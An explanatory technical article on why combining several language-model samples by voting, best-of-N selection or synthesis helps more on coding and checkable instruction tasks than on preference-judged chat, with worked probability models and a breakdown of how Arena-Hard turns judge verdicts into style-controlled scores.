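# Combining several model answers: why it helps on coding and checkable instructions and less on chat graded by preference

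## Combining several answers, and the two ways of grading the result

A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random, favoring more likely tokens, so the same prompt gives different replies on different runs. Each reply is called a *sample*. A developer who wants a better answer without retraining the model can draw several samples and turn them into one final answer, which is called *aggregation*. N is the number of samples.

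Combining several answers helps much more on some tasks than on others. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) reports tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. Voting among 32 samples raised its accuracy on 200 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set from 59% to 67.5%. On 120 open-ended prompts, a similar vote among 64 samples raised its score by 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 10, as graded by another language model. The two gains are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. But Ahmed and Elafifi treat differences below about 0.2 points on that scale as noise, and the open-ended gain is only slightly larger.

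### Three ways to turn samples into one answer

One example prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. The other, from Ahmed and Elafifi's open-ended set, is "Should I buy a horse?"

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced *majority voting*, also known as self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A prompt gets the model to reason in steps before it answers (a "chain of thought"), and the model writes many such chains, 40 in the main experiments. A program then extracts the final answer from each chain and returns the most common one. If a₁, …, a_N are the extracted answers, the vote returns the a that maximises Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the paper's worked example, about a woman selling eggs, two of three chains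 reach $18 by different routes and the third gets a wrong answer, so the vote returns $18. The method assumes that correct chains agree with each other more than mistaken ones do. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, add that a vote needs a fixed rule for ties and a fallback for when the program can't read any answer.

Suppose the coding prompt produces five programs, three of them correct. The three probably use different code, so a vote on the text ends in a five-way tie. Voting on what the programs return works better. Given the list [5, 5, 3], the three correct programs return 3, while the other two, which don't remove duplicates, return 5. The horse question has no such output to count. A program could reduce each reply to yes or no, but the person asking presumably wanted the reasons. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to problems whose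 answer comes from a fixed set, though they note that a good measure of agreement between texts would extend it. Ahmed and Elafifi's open-ended vote uses one such measure, grouping replies by meaning.

*Best-of-N* scores every sample and returns the one with the highest score. The quality of the result depends heavily on the *selector*, the method used to pick the answer. For the coding prompt, the selector can run each program on a few test lists and keep one that passes. For the horse question, it is more likely a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a number. *CoT-based Synthesizer* (2025) distinguishes scorers trained on labels that mark solutions right or wrong from those trained on rankings of which replies people preferred. Only the rankings make sense for advice. A developer can also skip the scorer, show a language model all N replies and ask for the number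 of the best one. Hariri and colleagues distinguish programs that run a definite check from learned evaluators, which only approximate the quality they are supposed to measure.

*Synthesis*, or fusion, gives a model the samples and has it write a new answer. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, give the prompt they used for a coding benchmark. It contains the problem, the samples under the heading "Reference Solutions", and instructions to review them, write a function that solves the problem and briefly explain the reasoning. The model never has to say which sample is best. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives models plenty of practice at writing and little at judging. The fusion prompts in *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, add that the model must answer as though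 addressing the task directly, because phrases like "combining the best of both responses" otherwise appear in the output. The model must also follow only the formatting that the task demands, since it tends to copy the formatting of the samples.

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* that best-of-N can never return anything better than the best sample in the pool, while a newly written answer can be better. Suppose all five programs are wrong. One removes duplicates but crashes when only a single number remains, and another checks for short lists but leaves the duplicates in. Selection can only return a wrong program, but a model that reads both can write a third that does both jobs. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that on about 1% of questions, every sample was wrong but the synthesised answer was right. Because this is rare, most of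 the benefit of synthesis on questions with a right answer must come from pools that already contain one. Synthesis has a more obvious appeal for the horse question, where one reply may be good on costs and another on the daily work. The new text can also be worse than its sources, if the model drops a correct step or adds a mistake.

These methods use extra computation to produce several complete answers, while a *reasoning model* uses it to write a long chain of thought before one final reply. A reasoning model learns to do this in training, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments reasoned in steps because the prompt showed them how. Hariri and colleagues give two examples of such training: DeepSeek-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for outputs that score well, and Phi-4-reasoning was trained on curated reasoning traces. A developer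 can easily combine the approaches by sampling a reasoning model 32 times and taking a vote.

### Graders that check and graders that prefer

A benchmark needs some way to score the final answer. On a *verifiable task* a program does this, marking the answer right or wrong.

For mathematics, the usual method is exact match. Ahmed and Elafifi's script takes the last boxed expression in the reply, or the last number if nothing is boxed, removes commas, spaces and a leading currency sign, and compares the result with the reference answer. Code is graded with unit tests, which run the program on inputs with known outputs. The function above should return 3 for [5, 5, 3] and None for [5, 5]. An incorrect program can still pass if the tests don't cover its mistake. If every test list looked like [4, 9, 2], with no repeated numbers, programs that mishandle duplicates would pass too.

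Constraint checkers do the same for instructions about the form of a reply. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that use 25 types of checkable instruction. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. Others fix the number of bullet points or forbid commas. These checks can still reject a correct reply. If a model is told to end an email with a particular sentence and puts that sentence in bold, a plain text comparison marks it wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts a reply that complies once a program has removed its bold and italic marks, its first line, its last line, or some combination of these. The loose score can accept a reply that breaks the instruction, because cutting the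 first line can bring an overlong reply under its limit. The benchmark excludes instructions such as "Write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned to follow IFEval's 25 types of instruction but few others. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts that cover 58 new constraints. One constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question.

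No program can mark the horse advice, so a person or a model has to judge which reply is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors send one message to two unnamed models, read both replies and vote. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Live voting costs too much for routine development, so developers often instead use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade replies.

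AlpacaEval works this way, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). It has 805 instructions. The model under evaluation and a fixed baseline model both answer each one, and the judge gives a probability that the first reply is the better of the two. The average over all instructions is the win rate:

win rate(m, b) = 100 · Eₓ[f(z_m, z_b, x)]

Here x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the replies of the model and the baseline, and f is the judge's probability. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%. This kind of benchmark is *preference-judged*, meaning its score is the rate at which a judge favours one set of replies over another. A model can therefore win with flawed replies if the baseline's are worse.

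A judge's criteria depend on its prompt. Arena-Hard is a preference-judged benchmark whose second version has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the Arena-Hard judge prompt. The judge must first write its own answer, then compare both replies with it and correct any mistakes, and then consider whether the replies are helpful, relevant and concise. Other judges score a single reply, as Ahmed and Elafifi's did on a scale from 1 to 10.

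If the same reward model both selects and grades replies, best-of-N can't score lower than the first reply, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the first, whether or not the selected reply is any better. Ahmed and Elafifi's selector has no access to the judge that grades the result.

### What the benchmark can check and what the system can check

How much combining answers helps depends both on whether the benchmark can check an answer and on whether the system can check it before replying.

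| Task | How the benchmark grades | What the system can check before it replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with an answer key | Compares the final answer with the key | Nothing directly; a vote or a score is a guess |
| Competition programming | Runs hidden test cases | Only the examples in the prompt, or tests it writes itself |
| Formal proof in the language Lean | Runs the proof checker | The same proof checker |
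| "Use less than 487 words" | Counts the words | The same count |
| "Should I buy a horse?" | A judge or a voter picks the better reply | Nothing directly; a reward model or judge can stand in |

On math problems, a set of samples often contains a correct answer that selection methods fail to pick. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, the larger set behind MATH-500. At least one sample was correct on 98.44% of the problems. This share is called *coverage*, and reaching it as a score would require using the answer key to pick the correct samples. Voting and reward models had to pick without the key. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement from any of these selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

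Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success for any method that selects as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct sample exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

When the system can run the benchmark's own check, as with Lean proofs, the second factor is 1 and the score equals coverage. The same is nearly true of word limits, although the system must first notice that the prompt sets one. Code is harder to classify. Brown and colleagues count CodeContests, a set of competition problems, among the tasks with an automatic verifier because it has test cases, even though the model never sees them. A system with only the examples in the problem statement might not reach the coverage figure, so a result on code is hard to interpret without knowing which tests the selector could run.

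### Two meanings of "instruction following"

Zhou et al. and Pyatkin et al. use "instruction following" to mean obeying constraints that a program can check. Dubois et al. use the term for open-ended tasks where a judge rates the quality of the reply, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) likewise describes AlpacaEval 2.0 as a benchmark for instruction-following assistants. Given the prompt "In under 100 words, should I buy a horse?", a grader like IFEval's would count the words, while one like AlpacaEval's would rate the advice.

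Scores on checkable constraints and scores based on preference can move in opposite directions. Pyatkin and colleagues further trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, with rewards from constraint checkers. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They also had GPT-4.1 rate replies to the benchmark prompts with the constraints removed, and the model from before the extra training scored higher. One over-trained model, asked about flower prices and required to include several keywords, printed the keywords over and over. Adding a reward model's score to the training signal reversed most of the drop on AlpacaEval 2, bringing the score to 31.6, but gave a lower IFEval score of 86.1. From here on, "instruction following" means following checkable constraints unless otherwise noted.

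### Four candidate explanations

Aggregation sometimes produces a large gain on a preference-judged benchmark. Li and colleagues' synthesis from three samples raised GPT-4o mini's AlpacaEval win rate by nearly eight points over a single reply. Any explanation of why aggregation tends to help less on chat must therefore allow for such gains. Four explanations remain plausible, and more than one may be true. The samples for a chat prompt may be so alike that choosing among them or merging them makes little difference. The samples may include better replies that the selector is too weak to find. The grader may respond so much to length and formatting that better content barely changes its verdict. Or the gains may be real but too small for the benchmark to distinguish from noise.

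## What the mathematics says about when combining helps

Simple probability models predict the gain from voting, coverage and best-of-N. Most assume the samples are independent. Some of the numbers below are invented to show how the formulas behave.

### Voting between two answers

Take a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly with probability p on each sample. With five samples, the majority is right if at least three of them are right:

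P(majority right) = 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four samples are correct. With p = 0.6 the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so a majority vote of five samples is right 68% of the time, compared with only 32% when p = 0.4. Voting increases the chance of getting whichever answer the model already gives most often. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which was originally about human juries.

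Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out what two extra votes add. Going from 2n+1 votes to 2n+3 changes the accuracy by

C(2n+1, n+1) · [p(1−p)]ⁿ⁺¹ · (2p−1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Two extra votes can only change the result when the existing votes split by a margin of one. The factor 2p−1 sets the direction: positive above one half, negative below it. At p = 0.6, going from one vote to three adds 4.8 percentage points, the next two votes add 3.5, and the two after that add 2.8.

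The size of the majority also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it leads by d votes:

P(right, given a lead of d) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵈ)

When each sample has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, a 5–0 vote is right 88% of the time. A 3–2 vote is right 60% of the time, which is no better than a single sample, so the whole gain from five votes comes from 5–0 and 4–1 votes.

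Because a benchmark mixes questions with different values of p, its score can rise and then fall as the number of votes increases. One of Liu's examples has 60% of questions at p = 0.8 and 40% at p = 0.3. A single sample scores 60% and five votes score 63%. With unlimited votes the score returns to 60%, because the vote gets every question in the first group right and every one in the second wrong. Liu cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 showed this pattern on multiple-choice physics questions.

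### Scattered errors and shared errors

When wrong votes are split among several answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose again that p = 0.4. If every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer, a vote over five samples is right 32% of the time, as before. If there are instead six wrong answers with a probability of 0.1 each, two correct votes are often enough, and the vote is right 60% of the time (with ties broken at random). *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) makes the same point with an answer of probability 0.35, which will probably win if its strongest rival has 0.1.

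This favours mathematics problems with numerical answers, since there are many ways to get a number wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, at each of the 500 MATH-500 problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%. The vote's accuracy therefore levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. On the remaining problems, extra samples make the vote more likely to return a wrong answer.

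Voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose K voters each err with probability ε, and the average correlation between two voters' errors is ρ. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives the variance of the share of voters who are wrong:

variance = ε(1−ε) · [1 + (K−1)ρ] / K

The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K when the correlation ρ is 0, but doesn't shrink at all when ρ is 1, because every voter repeats the first. In between, K voters carry as much information as K / (1 + (K−1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on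 9% of items.

The program draws repeated samples from one model independently, and Bay and Yearick found almost no extra correlation among attempts from the same run. But the samples all answer the same question. If the model gives the same wrong answer to that question 50% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, those odds apply to every sample, and drawing more doesn't change them.

### Weighting the votes of different models

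A developer who has several models can give their votes different weights. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for questions with K answer options. They shuffle the order of the options and assume that the models' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed. If model i is right with probability xᵢ, its vote should have the weight

wᵢ = ln[(K−1)xᵢ / (1−xᵢ)]

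If the models make errors independently, no rule that uses only their votes and accuracies has higher expected accuracy than weighting each vote by the natural log of the model's odds of being right. On a two-way question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the stronger model outvotes five of the weaker ones.

If all the accuracies are equal, so are the weights, and the best rule is a plain majority vote. Ai and colleagues apply this to repeated samples from one model. Under their assumptions, no other way of counting the final answers would do better on average. Improving on it would require other information, such as the reasoning in the samples or a test of the answers.

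Setting the weights requires knowing each model's accuracy, which normally takes an answer key. Ai and colleagues' second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, instead uses how often each pair of models agrees. In their example, two models are always right, two guess at random, and the question has two options. A majority vote ties whenever both guessers pick the wrong option, so with ties broken at random it succeeds 7/8 of the time. The two reliable models always agree with each other, while a guesser agrees with any other model only half the time. The method subtracts from each option's votes the number expected if the other models had answered differently, which breaks the tie in favour of the reliable pair. Ai and colleagues prove that, on average, the correct answer has at least as large a lead under this method as under majority voting.

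Ai and colleagues tested the methods on four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the weighted vote, with accuracies estimated from patterns of agreement, scored 90.4%, above majority voting at 89.3% but below the best single model at 91.0%. On UltraFeedback, where the models had to predict which of two replies a preference dataset favours, the weighted vote raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7%. The largest gain, from 17.2% to 24.8%, was on 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option. All of these tasks have a fixed list of options, and the best weights for open-ended questions are left as an open problem.

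### Coverage and what a test suite is worth

Coverage depends only on whether at least one sample is right. If each of N independent samples is right with probability p, all of them are wrong with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so

coverage = 1 − (1−p)ᴺ

With p = 0.3 and N = 8, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If the samples are programs and the developer has a perfect test suite, running the tests finds a correct program whenever there is one, so accuracy rises from 30% to 94%. Without tests or any other information, the developer can only pick a program at random, which gives the same 30% accuracy as a single sample. The other selectors fall between these two figures, unless their scores favour wrong programs.

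The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Bay and Yearick prove that applying it to a benchmark's average accuracy overestimates coverage. Suppose that half of the prompts have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.3, but eight samples now cover only 50% of the prompts. The overestimate is large for the samples that Brown and colleagues drew from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, where the model's average accuracy was 27%. If every problem had been equally hard, 15 samples would have covered 99% of them, but 100 samples covered only 82.9%.

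Training can also raise coverage while lowering single-sample accuracy. Ousherovitch and Tewari trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to maximise coverage at 64 samples. Coverage reached 67.6%, compared with 59.8% after ordinary training, while single-sample accuracy fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. A model that is less accurate on single samples can therefore be the better choice to pair with a test suite.

### Best-of-N when quality is a matter of degree

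Replies to the horse question are better or worse rather than right or wrong, so coverage doesn't apply. A common model treats the true quality of the samples for one prompt and the selector's scores for them as bivariate normal. True quality has standard deviation σ, the *within-prompt spread*, and its correlation with the score among those samples is r.

Write z for a sample's score in standard units, so that z = 1 means one standard deviation above the prompt's average score. In this model, a sample with score z has an expected quality of r·σ·z above the average. Best-of-N returns the sample with the highest z. If e_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal values, then

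expected gain = r · σ · e_N

The value of e_N is 0.56 for two samples, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for a hundred. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the formula and shows that e_N is at most √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. A perfect selector has r = 1 and gains σ·e_N, so r is also the fraction of the possible gain that a selector captures.

That correlation has to hold among replies to the same prompt. If a judge scores replies to easy prompts high and replies to hard prompts low, its scores may correlate well with quality over a whole dataset, yet it may be unable to choose between two replies to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that one judge's scores had a correlation with quality of 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. The formula predicts that this judge would capture 27% of the possible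 gain. The judge captured 21%, and Landesberg attributes the difference partly to its many tied scores.

Preference-judged benchmarks report win rates, so the gain needs converting. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a strength θ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The difference in strength is the log-odds of winning, ln[P/(1−P)]. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance.

This example measures quality on the log-odds scale and uses the made-up values σ = 0.3, r = 0.4 and N = 8. A spread of 0.3 means that a reply one standard deviation above average beats an average reply 57% of the time. The expected gain is 0.4 × 0.3 × 1.42 = 0.17, so best-of-eight wins about 54% of the time against single samples from the same model, compared with 50% without selection. (Strictly, the win rate is an average over all pairs of replies, but the difference is negligible with such a small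 spread.) Increasing N from 8 to 100 would raise the win rate only to about 57%.

### Three ways to lose the gain

The calculation so far assumes that the grader gives full credit for any improvement in quality. To relax this, let g be the change in the grader's log-odds for each unit of true quality. The shift in log-odds on the benchmark is then

shift = g · r · σ · e_N

The table changes one input at a time, again with invented values and eight samples.

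| Case | Spread σ | Selector correlation r | Grader sensitivity g | Shift in log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.17 | 54% |
| Samples more alike | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.06 | 51% |
| Weaker selector | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Less sensitive grader | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Perfect selector | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 60% |

Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them can keep the gain small. A win rate of 51% isn't enough to identify which factor was responsible, so testing the first three explanations for weak results on chat requires separate measurements of how much the samples differ, how well the selector ranks them, and what the grader rewards. Improving one factor may also help little while another is close to zero.

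A grader can also reward something other than quality, such as length. If the selector tends to pick longer replies too, the win rate can rise even though the replies are no better.

The coding example does well on all three counts. With p = 0.3, a pool of eight programs usually contains both right and wrong ones, the test suite distinguishes them, and replacing a wrong program with a right one earns a full point on the benchmark. Selection can't improve the result on coding prompts where every sample is right or every sample is wrong, however good the tests are.

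### When more samples make the pick worse

In the bivariate normal model, more samples always help a little if r is positive. This depends on the selector's errors being equally large for good and bad replies. If the errors are larger for bad replies, a few bad replies will get very high scores, and a big enough pool will probably contain one of these.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes best-of-N for answers that are either right or wrong, assuming independent samples and continuous reward-model scores. If each sample is right with probability p, about Np of the N samples are right and N(1−p) are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores matter most when N is small, but when N is large the result depends on the upper tails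 of the two score distributions.

As samples are added, accuracy can follow four main patterns: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, fall before it rises, or rise before it falls. A second sample helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. As the number of samples keeps growing, accuracy tends to 1 if the scores of right answers have the stronger upper tail, and to 0 if the scores of wrong answers do.

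For normally distributed scores, let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w those for wrong answers. Accuracy rises and then falls when μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c. The wrong answers' top score catches up at roughly

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means differ by 1, N* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 260 when they differ by 0.3. In a test with 16 samples, the same reward model could therefore look reliable on one problem and already be doing harm on another. N* is an approximation for large N and doesn't give the exact best number of samples.

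An imperfect selector also improves more slowly when it does improve. The failure rate shrinks exponentially with a perfect checker, roughly as e^(−Np), but Yano and colleagues find that it shrinks roughly as a negative power of N when reward scores are normally distributed.

Yano and colleagues checked the theory on simulated scores, which followed the four patterns, and on six reward models that scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and competition programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had larger variance, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall. They also propose a rule that estimates N* from the scores alone and stops sampling there. With a reward model especially prone to this problem, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy declined. They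 leave open-ended tasks to future work.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, have a formula that also covers graded quality. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of samples whose score is at quantile u for their prompt, so that u = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of samples. The expected quality of the best-of-N pick is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

As N grows, the weight N·uᴺ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, about half of it is above the 99th percentile, so a selector can rank most replies well and still fail if it gives its highest scores to poor ones.

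Gui and colleagues then suppose that the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that quality has a maximum. The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. With normal errors, the pick's quality keeps rising towards the maximum. With Laplace errors, where large errors are more common, it levels off below the maximum. If large errors are more common still, it eventually returns to the prompt's average, the same as picking at random. If the worst replies have the largest errors, even normal errors can make the pick worse than a random one.

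Such failures were rare in their data. They examined 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task, with 32 replies per prompt. In six, the top-scoring eighth of replies was less accurate than the average reply, and all six involved the coding benchmark MBPP+. Code gains so much from best-of-N because developers can run tests, so using a learned scorer instead may lose that advantage. All five tasks were verifiable, so the low failure rate may not carry over to chat.

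### Why synthesis can beat the best sample

Even a perfect selector gains at most σ·e_N, which corresponds to a 60% win rate in the table. Synthesis can exceed this limit by combining the best parts of different samples.

Suppose a reply to the horse question has four equally important parts (costs, daily work, the rider's experience and alternatives to buying) whose quality varies independently. If the whole reply has spread σ, each part has spread σ/2, since variances add. A perfect selector chooses the best whole reply and gains σ·e_N. A perfect editor combines the best version of each part and gains 4 × (σ/2) × e_N, twice as much. With m parts, the editor gains √m times as much as the selector. In the example with σ = 0.3 and eight samples, perfect editing would win about 70% of the time, compared with 60% for perfect selection.

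This advantage depends on the samples having different strengths. If the reply that is best on costs is also best on everything else, the editor gains no more than the selector. The model must also recognise the better version of each part. If its judgement of each part correlated at 0.4 with true quality, the win rate would be about 58%, compared with 54% for best-of-eight with an equally weak selector. The parts also have to fit together. One sample's advice to lease a horse may contradict another's budget for buying one.

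For right-or-wrong answers, the chance that synthesis succeeds has two parts:

P(success) = coverage × a + (1 − coverage) × b

Here a is the chance of giving a correct answer when the pool contains one, and b is the chance when it doesn't. Selection has b = 0. Synthesis can have a positive b, but with 94% coverage even b = 0.5 would add only three percentage points, so a matters far more. If the model drops or spoils correct answers so often that a falls to 0.7, synthesis with the same b succeeds only about 69% of the time. Selection with a perfect test suite succeeds 94% of the time, because it returns a correct program unchanged whenever the pool contains one.

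## How Arena-Hard turns a judge's verdicts into a score

Arena-Hard gives each model a single score that estimates how often an LLM judge would prefer its replies to those of a fixed baseline model. Whether a real improvement from combining answers shows up in the score depends on how the benchmark calculates it and how much it varies when nothing has improved.

### Choosing the prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard with BenchBuilder, a pipeline that picks hard prompts without human help. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. A clustering program sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity,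 technical accuracy and real-world application. The pipeline dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged less than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video has all seven qualities, while "Yo, what up my brother" has none. "Should I buy a horse?" would probably fail the filter, because it concerns real life but isn't technical or specific. Arena-Hard filters prompts this way because easy ones do little to separate models. When Li, Chiang and colleagues compared pairs of models on prompts at each quality score, the stronger model's lead became clearer as the score rose.

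The 500 hard prompts in version 2.0 are new, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the benchmark's code repository. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that 253 of them are coding prompts and 247 are mathematics prompts, so the set is very different from everyday chat. Yorke notes that most of the prompts still have no answer a program could verify, and the benchmark uses a judge to evaluate all of them.

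The first version compares models with a baseline, the early GPT-4-0314, and uses GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In version 2.0, the baseline is o3-mini for hard prompts and, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The code's default judge is GPT-4.1, but the official configuration in the documentation is Gemini 2.5 with style control. Published scores are comparable only if they use the same version, baseline and judge.

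### From two replies to a verdict

The judge sees the prompt and two replies, A and B. It checks both against its own answer and weighs how helpful, relevant and concise they are. It then considers creativity, if the task calls for it, and any important information missing from the replies. If the prompt is ambiguous, the judge is instructed to favor asking for clarification over guessing. It explains its reasoning, then chooses one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

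The judge does this twice for each prompt, with the replies in opposite orders, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts. Judges often favour one position, and using both orders cancels this advantage on average. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when the same reply came second.

The judge can give only five verdicts, so a reply can improve without changing its result. If the judge already considers a reply slightly better than the baseline's, an aggregated reply with one more useful detail may get the same verdict.

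### Twenty verdicts worked through

The scoring treats each verdict as one or more games. A strong preference counts as three wins for the preferred model, a slight preference as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose a candidate model answers ten prompts and receives these 20 verdicts:

| Verdict on the candidate | Verdicts | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 9 | 9 |
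| Slightly better | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Slightly worse | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Significantly worse | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 17 |

The score is 17/30, or 56.7%. Changing one "slightly worse" verdict to "slightly better" gives the candidate 18 wins in 30 games, or 60.0%. Changing one "significantly worse" to "slightly worse" instead leaves the candidate with 17 wins but reduces the number of games to 28, which raises the score slightly more, to 60.7%. The five strong verdicts account for half of all the games, so an aggregation method that prevents occasional very bad replies could raise the score more than one that improves good replies.

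In the same proportions, 1,000 verdicts produce 1,500 games, so turning one narrow defeat into a narrow win adds only 0.07 points. Raising the score by one point takes a net 15 such changes.

### Fitting the models together, with and without style

Arena-Hard's code puts the games of all the models on the leaderboard into one Bradley-Terry fit. With the baseline's strength fixed at 0 and the candidate's written as β, the candidate's chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^−β). If the candidate has W wins in G games, the fit chooses the β that maximises

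W · ln P + (G − W) · ln(1 − P)

The maximum is at P = W/G, the weighted share from the example. Every model plays only the baseline, so the other models don't affect this result.

They do matter once the fit includes style. Style control adds four measurements of how the two replies differ:

ln[P/(1−P)] = β + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here z₁ compares the lengths of the replies in tokens. The others compare how densely the replies use headers, bold text and lists in markdown, a simple notation for formatting. Each γ is the effect of one feature on the verdict, and all the models share the same four. For length, the code starts from the relative difference

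(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

and then normalises it. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and replies of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. The adjusted score uses β alone, and estimates how often the candidate would win if the two replies had the same style.

Suppose every reply from the candidate in the example has a normalised length difference of 0.5, the effect of length is γ₁ = 0.3, and formatting is equal. The raw score of 56.7% corresponds to log-odds of 0.27. Length accounts for 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of this, which leaves β = 0.12 and an adjusted score of 53%. γ₁ can't be estimated from this candidate's verdicts alone, because its length difference is the same on every prompt. The estimate has to come from verdicts on other models, whose replies are relatively long on some prompts and short on others.

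The adjustment is needed because a model can raise its raw score just by giving more detail. But the adjustment can also hide part of a real gain from aggregation. A synthesised reply to a coding prompt may be longer because it handles a case that the single samples missed. The regression accounts for the reply's length but not the reason for it, so it still subtracts the usual advantage of a longer reply.

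### The interval around a score

To estimate the uncertainty, the code randomly draws a new set of comparisons from the old one, with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the model again. The code repeats this 100 times and reports a bootstrap interval, the range that contains most of the results.

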